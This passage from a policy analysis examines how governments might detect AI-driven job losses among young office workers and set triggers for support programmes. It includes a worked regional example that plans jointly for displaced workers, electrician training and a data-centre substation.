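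This study shows how long detection can take in practice. The young workers' employment began to diverge around the start of 2023, and the researchers first documented it in August 2025, about two and a half years later. ADP's records were available almost at once, but the gap took time to stand out from ordinary variation, and the researchers had to think of splitting the data by age and exposure. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now tracks the gap monthly, so officials could notice further changes much sooner. A six-month detection lag is therefore realistic only for a change that somebody is already looking for.

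A trigger based on the gap would also need a fixed method of measuring it. On the same July 2025 data, the researchers' original method gave 13% and their current one gives 15%, so a law set to take effect at 15% would have been triggered under the current method but not the original.

Job advertisements give similar but weaker evidence. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an analysis by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But AI also makes advertisements easier to write, and employers may post some with little intention of hiring.

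### Layoffs and unemployment

If employers adjust by not hiring, indicators based on layoffs will miss it. In late November 2026, first-time claims for unemployment benefits in the US fell to their lowest in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Layoffs in October were the lowest since mid-2024. A ministry using these figures as its signals would be reassured, though neither counts graduates who can't find a first job. Layoff notices come only 60 days earlier than claims, and they also miss people who were never hired.

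In the same analysis that Irwin and Brown report, researchers estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has risen by 4.4 million. The researchers conclude that the gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. The fall in employment has been observed, but the 1.5 million estimate depends on extending the earlier trend, and the US workforce has shrunk over the past year.

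The official jobs figures for November, published on 4 December, were hard to read even without the question of AI.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Change in jobs, November | −6,000 (economists expected about +90,000) |
| Change in jobs, November, by ADP's count | +76,000 |
| Change in jobs, October | +165,000, revised to +144,000 |
| Change in jobs, September | +60,000, revised to +3,000 |
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% (4.5% a year earlier) |
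| Labour force, change since November 2025 | About −1.04 million |

The revisions come from late replies by employers and new seasonal adjustments (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, 2026). They can be larger than the job losses a planner is trying to detect. Karger and colleagues' fast-progress scenario implied a loss of about 400,000 jobs a year to AI, or 33,000 a month, while the September revision alone was 57,000. A loss of that size would be undetectable in one month's figure, but over a year it would halve average job growth, now 67,000 a month. This is why the detection lag is six months to a year.

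The unemployment rate can miss job losses because it counts only people who are looking for work. The labour force shrank by 1.04 million people, and if they were all still in it and unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6% instead of 4.0%. Economists mostly attribute the shrinkage to retirement and tighter immigration rules, so few of these people are likely to have left because of AI. The calculation shows only how much the rate can miss when people stop looking for work.

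Most other governments have less data than this. *Labor Data Readiness in the Age of AI* (2026), a report by the consultancy Access Partnership, covers 21 countries, of which only 57% publish labour force data monthly. The international classification of occupations dates from 2008 and its next revision is due around 2030, so statisticians have no category for some new jobs.

### Why economists disagree about the cause

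White-collar hiring slowed at about the time ChatGPT appeared, but interest rates also rose sharply from 2022, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists the correction for overhiring alongside automation as a cause.

The timing also gives sceptics some support. Iscenko and Millet report that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and Brookings studied how the mix of occupations changed over the 33 months after its release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a broadly stable labour market, and Nolan (2025) reports that most of the shifts they found had begun by 2021. But the study ended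 in the summer of 2025, and data covering all occupations and ages could easily hide a change confined to people in their early twenties.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations on their own data. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or allow for interest rates and remote work, and it has kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some of it predates generative AI, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains part of it, since the age pattern and the concentration in automated work are hard to explain otherwise, but nobody yet knows how much.

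Whether a government needs to prove that AI caused job losses depends on the policy. A levy on firms that replace staff with AI requires evidence that AI was the reason, but a benefit for people who have lost office jobs doesn't, unless the law makes the cause a condition, as American trade assistance does. A ministry that expects years of argument about causes should base its triggers on what has happened to workers.

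### False alarms and missed ones

Any trigger sensitive enough to catch most real changes will also give some false alarms. In December 2025 the American unemployment rate for November came out at 4.6%, up from 4.0% that January, and The Spokesman-Review's *Unemployment rate rises, signaling weakness in the economy* described new warning signs. A rule that started payments after a half-point rise within a year would have started them then, but a year later the rate was back at 4.0%.

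Haasnoot, who helped to develop adaptive pathways, and two Dutch colleagues examined this problem in 2018 for the Netherlands' long-term flood and water planning. They wanted signals that were measurable, timely, reliable and convincing to the people who had to act, with an institution ready to respond. These aims conflict. Flood planners care most about the highest river flows, but these vary so much from year to year that a real trend could take decades to show. A steadier measure, such as average winter flow, could reveal a change sooner, but it is a less direct guide to floods. Similarly, junior hiring could reveal a change sooner than total employment, but it is a less direct guide to the overall effect on jobs.

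An invented example shows how to choose between a sensitive rule and a strict one. Of 100 regions, ten are about to lose many office jobs.

| | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regions where the rule starts action | 35 | 8 |
| Correct | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 27 | 4 |
| Missed regions | 2 | 6 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 9 times a false alarm | **45** | 58 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 3 times a false alarm | 33 | **22** |

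The sensitive rule is better than the strict rule when missing a region is nine times as bad as a false alarm, even though more than three-quarters of its alarms are false. The two rules are equally good when missing a region is about six times as bad. A sensitive rule therefore suits cheap steps, such as calling in extra caseworkers or opening a review, and a strict rule suits expensive ones, such as paying for thousands of training places. A ministry can use both rules on the same indicator, but it needs to watch for fatigue, because officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore the next one.

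### The triggers in American unemployment insurance

Extended Benefits, the US standby programme that pays extra weeks of unemployment benefits, has used automatic triggers for decades. The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, which is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are drawing ordinary benefits. The extra weeks start when that rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States may add a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 110% of its level in the same months of either of the previous two years.

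The comparison with earlier years prevents false alarms in states where unemployment is always high, but it also ends help too soon. Suppose unemployment jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there. In the third year the state compares 9% with 9%, fails the test and stops the extra payments, although just as many people are out of work. To avoid this after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let states look back three years instead of two.

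These triggers would respond poorly to AI. In a state with 3 million workers and 4% unemployment, 30,000 displaced office workers would raise the rate to only 5% even if none of them found another job, far below the 6.5% threshold. The insured rate would miss young people whom employers never hired, because most haven't worked enough to claim benefits. It also stops counting people when their ordinary benefits run out. Governments could correct these faults with figures for particular occupations and areas, but those figures are noisier because the samples are small.

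### Whether triggers should bind

Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should treat indicators as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy changed little each time. They argue that thresholds are hard to set in advance, that experts disagree about what the thresholds mean once AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They favour explicit triggers for reassessing plans, with people deciding what to do next.

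US jobs figures show how a fixed threshold can become outdated. In 2024 economists thought the economy needed more than 150,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population. They now think it needs between zero and 40,000. A law written in 2024 to start emergency help whenever job growth averaged less than 100,000 a month would have kept that help running throughout 2026, even as unemployment fell.

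A binding trigger removes the twelve months that the legislature takes in the 36-month chain above. Legislators may also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whose voters will benefit. Lund and colleagues argue that a policy built on several scenarios, with clear triggers for each response, can hold up better when a forecast is wrong than a policy built on that forecast. Based on its crisis games, RAND recommended spending powers that take effect when job losses reach a set level. Governments ignored one AI milestone after another, which could mean that the milestones were poor triggers or that reviews without consequences don't lead to action.

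The two positions conflict less once the ministry separates measures of AI from measures of harm. An automatic payment triggered by an AI's exam score would be a mistake, because the score doesn't show whether anyone needs help. Unemployment among former office workers is a better trigger, and a false alarm would do less harm than a delay because few people would claim. Binding rules therefore suit payments that people claim only when they need them, especially if parliament can cancel them, but not regulations or large construction projects, which are harder to undo.

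A ministry might write its rules like this, with values of its own choosing.

| Signal | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | AI completes software projects of several weeks unaided | Officials revise the arrival distribution within a month |
| Junior hiring | The gap for young workers widens by two points in each of two half-years, in payroll records and in the national survey | The minister presents the draft law to parliament or publishes reasons for waiting |
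| Unemployment among former office workers | One point above its lowest level in five years, for three months, whatever the cause | Payments start automatically |

Requiring two sources for the junior hiring trigger guards against a quirk in one company's records but adds some delay. The five-year comparison avoids the flaw that causes Extended Benefits to end during a long slump. The last rule would still miss people who have never held an office job, so the ministry would need a separate rule for them, perhaps based on how many graduates have jobs a year after leaving university.

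## Planning for jobs and data centres together: a worked regional example

A regional government may have to plan for a new data centre and for AI's effects on office workers in the same few years. Different departments usually make these plans, but each plan affects the other. Data centres need electricians and other tradespeople, who take years to train. Building a data centre creates thousands of jobs, most of which end when it opens. The world's stock of AI chips also limits how much office work AI can do at once, so new data centres may give some warning of faster automation.

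Kansas City is already dealing with both job losses and data centre growth. At least 50 data centres are running, under construction or proposed in the area, according to KCUR's *Kansas City's AI data center building boom could hurt regional job market* (2026). The area lost about 3,600 jobs overall in 2025, while construction employment grew by 9.3%.

### Electricians and their apprenticeships

Most American electricians train through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Contractors typically finish a large data centre in one to two years, so if a region takes on extra apprentices when construction starts, they will qualify after the building has opened. Apprentices do useful work while they learn, but they need supervision from qualified electricians, who are in short supply.

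Unemployment in construction fell to a record low of 3.1% in August 2026, according to the trade body Associated General Contractors of America (2026). Daily Journal of Commerce's *Data center demands are adding pressure to a tight construction labor market* (2026) reports that 87% of firms in the association's annual survey had vacancies for hourly craft jobs. Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) reports that about 58% of firms saw more competition for workers because of data centres, and nearly half felt pressure on wages. Contractors benefit when governments pay for training, so they have an interest in describing a severe shortage. The unemployment rate is harder to dispute because it comes from government data.

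The Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects 81,000 openings a year for electricians. Most of those openings will come from people retiring or changing occupation, and employers will fill many of them, so the figure doesn't measure a shortfall. The bureau expects the number of electricians, about 819,000 in 2024, to grow by only 77,000 over ten years.

The shortage also affects builders who have nothing to do with AI. Gene Lantrip builds homes in Abilene, Texas, near the Stargate campus that OpenAI will use. He says in KSAT's *Data center boom strains Texas homebuilders’ need for electricians* (2026) that his houses now take two months longer to build because the campus pays electricians twice what his subcontractors can. An Abilene electrician knew of a firm that lost 42 workers in one day, according to IT之家's *美国 AI 巨头争抢熟练建筑工，有电气公司一天被挖走 42 人* (2026).

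Regions mostly cope by bringing in workers from elsewhere. At the peak, Kansas City's electricians' union had 1,200 travelling members working alongside its own 3,700. Texas has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there. Travelling workers can cover a peak in one region but not in every region at once.

The Kansas City union has also expanded its training, from 90 first-year apprentices in 2021 to about 220 in 2026. Meta offers a four-week course, though unions argue that four-year apprenticeships produce more well-rounded workers, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*. A short course can supply helpers quickly, but a licence takes years of practice.

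Few displaced office workers could move into the trade this way. If 10,000 people a year lost office jobs in a region with a class the size of Kansas City's, the class could take only about 2% of them, even if they filled every place.

### Construction jobs that end

Goldman Sachs estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 American jobs above the industry's wider trend since 2022, according to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Its June estimate was 212,000. The bank has also counted 208,000 announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI since May 2023. Subtracting the layoffs from the added jobs would be a mistake, because the two figures cover different periods and the layoff count leaves out people whom employers never hired.

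The national boom may last a while. *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects AI investment's boost to economic growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. That boost depends on how fast spending rises, so it can shrink while spending is still rising. In June, the bank's analysts thought the largest cloud companies could spend 45% more in 2027 than in 2026.

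For a single site, the decline is much easier to predict.

| Site | Construction workers | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Typical building in Virginia | 1,500 at the peak | About 50, half of them on contract |
| Meta, Kansas City | 1,500 at the peak | About 100 |
| Nebius, near Kansas City (proposed) | 1,200 | About 130 |
| Stargate, Abilene (early 2025 figures) | 1,500 | About 100 |
| Stargate, Abilene (August 2026 figures) | 9,000 | 1,000 expected |

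The Virginia figures come from JLARC, the state legislature's audit body, and the Kansas City figures from KCUR. The earlier Abilene figures come from Mint's *The AI data-centre boom is a job-creation bust*. The later ones come from Oracle, one of the companies behind the campus, as reported in Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026). Permanent staff number about a tenth of the construction workforce or fewer.

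Union leaders in Kansas City answer that all construction work is temporary, and that a steady run of projects gives people careers. Electricians also return to finished data centres to replace outdated equipment. The leaders' reply is fair as long as voters keep allowing new projects close enough for the same workers to reach.

Researchers disagree about how many jobs a data centre brings to the wider area. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared employment in counties before and after their first data centre opened with employment in similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 4.1% in metropolitan counties and hardly at all in less populous ones. In a metropolitan county with 100,000 jobs, a 4.1% rise would add about 4,100.

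Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, puts the gain at only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, with no change in wages. Counties that attract data centres were already growing faster than others, so Bahar and Wright compared places that got a data centre with places where developers announced one and then cancelled it. This makes their estimate the safer one for a budget, although it relies on only 52 cancelled projects. A region should plan for a few hundred lasting jobs and not count on more.

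### Compute as a limit on automation

Even if AI could do all of an accountant's work, employers couldn't replace every accountant at once without enough chips to run it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, includes this limit. In the model, investment adds to the stock of compute, and the stock determines both which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them.

Epoch AI used 2025 data to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could run. GPT-5 produced an estimated 19 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would use about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million,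 with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power gives about 100,000.

More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips manufacturers will ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Because software can work day and night, 33 million agents working at a person's pace would put in as many hours as about 140 million full-time staff. Some of that capacity would go to research and video recommendations instead of office work. Still, at this scale, limits on compute would not protect 10,000 jobs in one region.

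The limit is also hard to infer from the number of chips. Total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' peak performance grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). When Epoch AI checked its model against a real system, the chips delivered about half the predicted output. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Better software can therefore raise the limit within months, even if nothing new is built.

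Construction still gives some warning, because it is visible about two years before a large site is finished. Planners can use the national total of construction to judge whether compute will be scarce, but a local building site is no sign that local employers are about to automate, because a data centre in Texas can serve offices almost anywhere. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal takes about 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a long answer.

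The price of AI services may be a more useful signal. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply. If that pushes prices up, some employers will find it cheaper to keep staff. If prices then fell, those jobs would quickly lose that protection.

### Support for the region's office workers

The example region's figures are invented but realistic in scale. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over a decade, according to International Business Times UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Spread evenly, that would be about 10,000 people a year in a region with 1.1 million workers. In the example, all 10,000 are office workers, and existing programmes can handle 2,000 of them.

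Expanded programmes would be worth $11,250 to each of the other 8,000, after allowing for the cost to taxpayers. For comparison, American wage insurance raised older workers' earnings by over $18,000 in four years. A year without the expansion therefore costs:

**8,000 × $11,250 = $90 million**

Keeping the expanded programmes ready costs $10 million a year. Under the readiness rule, the region should be ready when the chance of displacement reaches 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. The illustrative distribution reaches 10% at the end of 2029. The expansion takes three years, so work should start now, at the end of 2026.

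Each row of the table below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Chance of arrival at readiness | Ready by | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | End of 2029 | **End of 2026** |
| 20,000 displaced a year | 5% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2025 |
| 5,000 displaced a year | 23% | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2028 |
| Support worth half as much per worker | 18% | Early 2031 | Early 2028 |
| Readiness costs twice as much | 18% | Early 2031 | Early 2028 |
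| Forecast of a reader who leans fast | 10% | Late 2028 | Late 2025 |
| Forecast of a reader who leans slow | 10% | Early 2031 | Early 2028 |
| Lead time of one year | 10% | End of 2029 | End of 2028 |
| Lead time of nine years | 10% | End of 2029 | End of 2020 |

The lead time matters most. A region that also has to replace its payment software could need nine years in all, so it should have started in 2020. It would now do better to look for a way to avoid replacing it, such as paying people through an existing benefit.

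The number of displaced workers has the next largest effect, because existing programmes take 2,000 people however many lose their jobs. Halving displacement to 5,000 cuts the number without support by more than 60%, from 8,000 to 3,000. Regional officials should therefore spend more effort on estimating how many people will need help than on choosing between AI forecasts.

Missing one of these dates by a few months adds little to the expected cost, so the region has time to check its figures first.

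### The substation

A developer now asks the region's utility to connect a 1 GW data centre, which needs a $400 million substation. If the developer cancels after the utility has built the substation, other customers could use half its capacity, so the loss would be $200 million. The utility puts the chance of cancellation at 40%.

**expected loss = 40% × $200 million = $80 million**

The utility should demand security for the whole $200 million, in cash or as a bank's letter of credit. An $80 million deposit would cover the loss on average, but the utility has only one campus to plan for, and if the developer pulled out, other customers would have to pay the remaining $120 million. A serious developer can afford the full amount, since it is at most 0.5% of what a gigawatt campus costs.

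| Change | Expected loss | Worst case, and security to demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | **$200 million** |
| Chance of cancellation 10% | $20 million | $200 million |
| Chance of cancellation 70% | $140 million | $200 million |
| No other customer can use the substation | $160 million | $400 million |
| Substation costs $600 million | $120 million | $300 million |
| Utility builds half, and the rest once the campus takes power | $40 million | $100 million |

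The size of the security depends on how much the utility spends before the campus takes power and how much of that spending goes on equipment other customers could use. It doesn't depend on the chance of cancellation, which people are likely to argue about most. So the utility should find out who else nearby needs capacity before it negotiates. Building the substation in two halves also suits the developer, because large campuses open in phases, although in practice the first half would probably cost more than half the total.

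The 40% is probably too high for a project that has reached construction, because developers drop most speculative requests before the utility has spent much. But some projects still fail late, and not always because of the developer. In January 2026 the village of DeForest, Wisconsin, abruptly cancelled a $12 billion proposal after its staff had worked on it for months, according to *Construction industry resilient despite higher prices* (Duran, 2026). A developer will resist forfeiting $200 million because a council changed its mind. The region should settle the planning permission before the utility orders anything, and the contract should state who pays if a public body withdraws.

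### Putting both plans on one calendar

Suppose the grid connection takes five years, so the campus opens at the end of 2031. An apprentice who starts in early 2027 will qualify in 2031 or early 2032, when the building work is nearly over. The region should therefore base its apprentice numbers on the retirements and grid repairs it expects anyway, and bring in travelling workers for the construction peak.

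Stargate's Abilene campus, which is slightly larger, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. If the example campus also employs 3,000 at its peak and 300 once it opens, and a quarter of the builders are travellers, as in Kansas City, about 2,000 local people will need new work when construction ends. They would fill every place in the region's existing programmes. On the illustrative distribution, there is a 25% chance that office workers are already losing their jobs by then. If the expanded programmes weren't ready, all 10,000 office workers would be without support instead of 8,000, which would add $22.5 million to that year's cost. Many of the builders would find work at another site, and the region could also schedule its own projects, such as schools, for 2032.

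The campus could help pay for the programmes. Although Abilene gave Stargate an 85% tax reduction, Oracle expects the city to receive about $30 million a year, three times the cost of readiness in the example. But the programmes have to be ready two years before the campus opens, and a cancelled campus would pay nothing. The region should fund the first years from other sources and use the campus's taxes to expand the programmes later.

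The two risks are also linked. If AI disappoints, the developer is more likely to cancel, but fewer office workers will lose their jobs. If AI advances quickly, the campus will probably be busy while the programmes are overwhelmed. This gives the region a partial hedge, which a recession could remove. Goldman Sachs warned in October that companies facing weak demand may speed up automation to cut costs, and a recession could also deprive the developer of finance. The region would then face an unused substation and a wave of layoffs at the same time. The security would be worth most then, because the region would be least able to cover the loss.

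### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that displacement runs at a steady 10,000 people a year once it begins. If it started at 3,000 a year and grew, the region would have time to expand its programmes in steps, but a sudden surge would overwhelm even the expanded programmes. The example also treats all displaced workers alike, although older workers tend to have larger and longer-lasting losses.

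Other residents bear costs that appear in neither calculation. Yue and Zeng found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data centre opened, though they are less sure of this than of their other results. Bahar and Wright found that house prices rose by 2 to 5%, which helps owners and hurts tenants. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, found that the rise in electricity prices comes later than the construction boom, so planners who judge the campus in its first years will see the benefits before some of the costs.

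Finally, the region's plan depends on what other regions do. If every region recruited travelling electricians for 2030, there would be too few and the campus would open late. Workers who lost office jobs might also move to a neighbouring region with better support, so a region that prepared well could end up paying to support more than its own 10,000 displaced workers.
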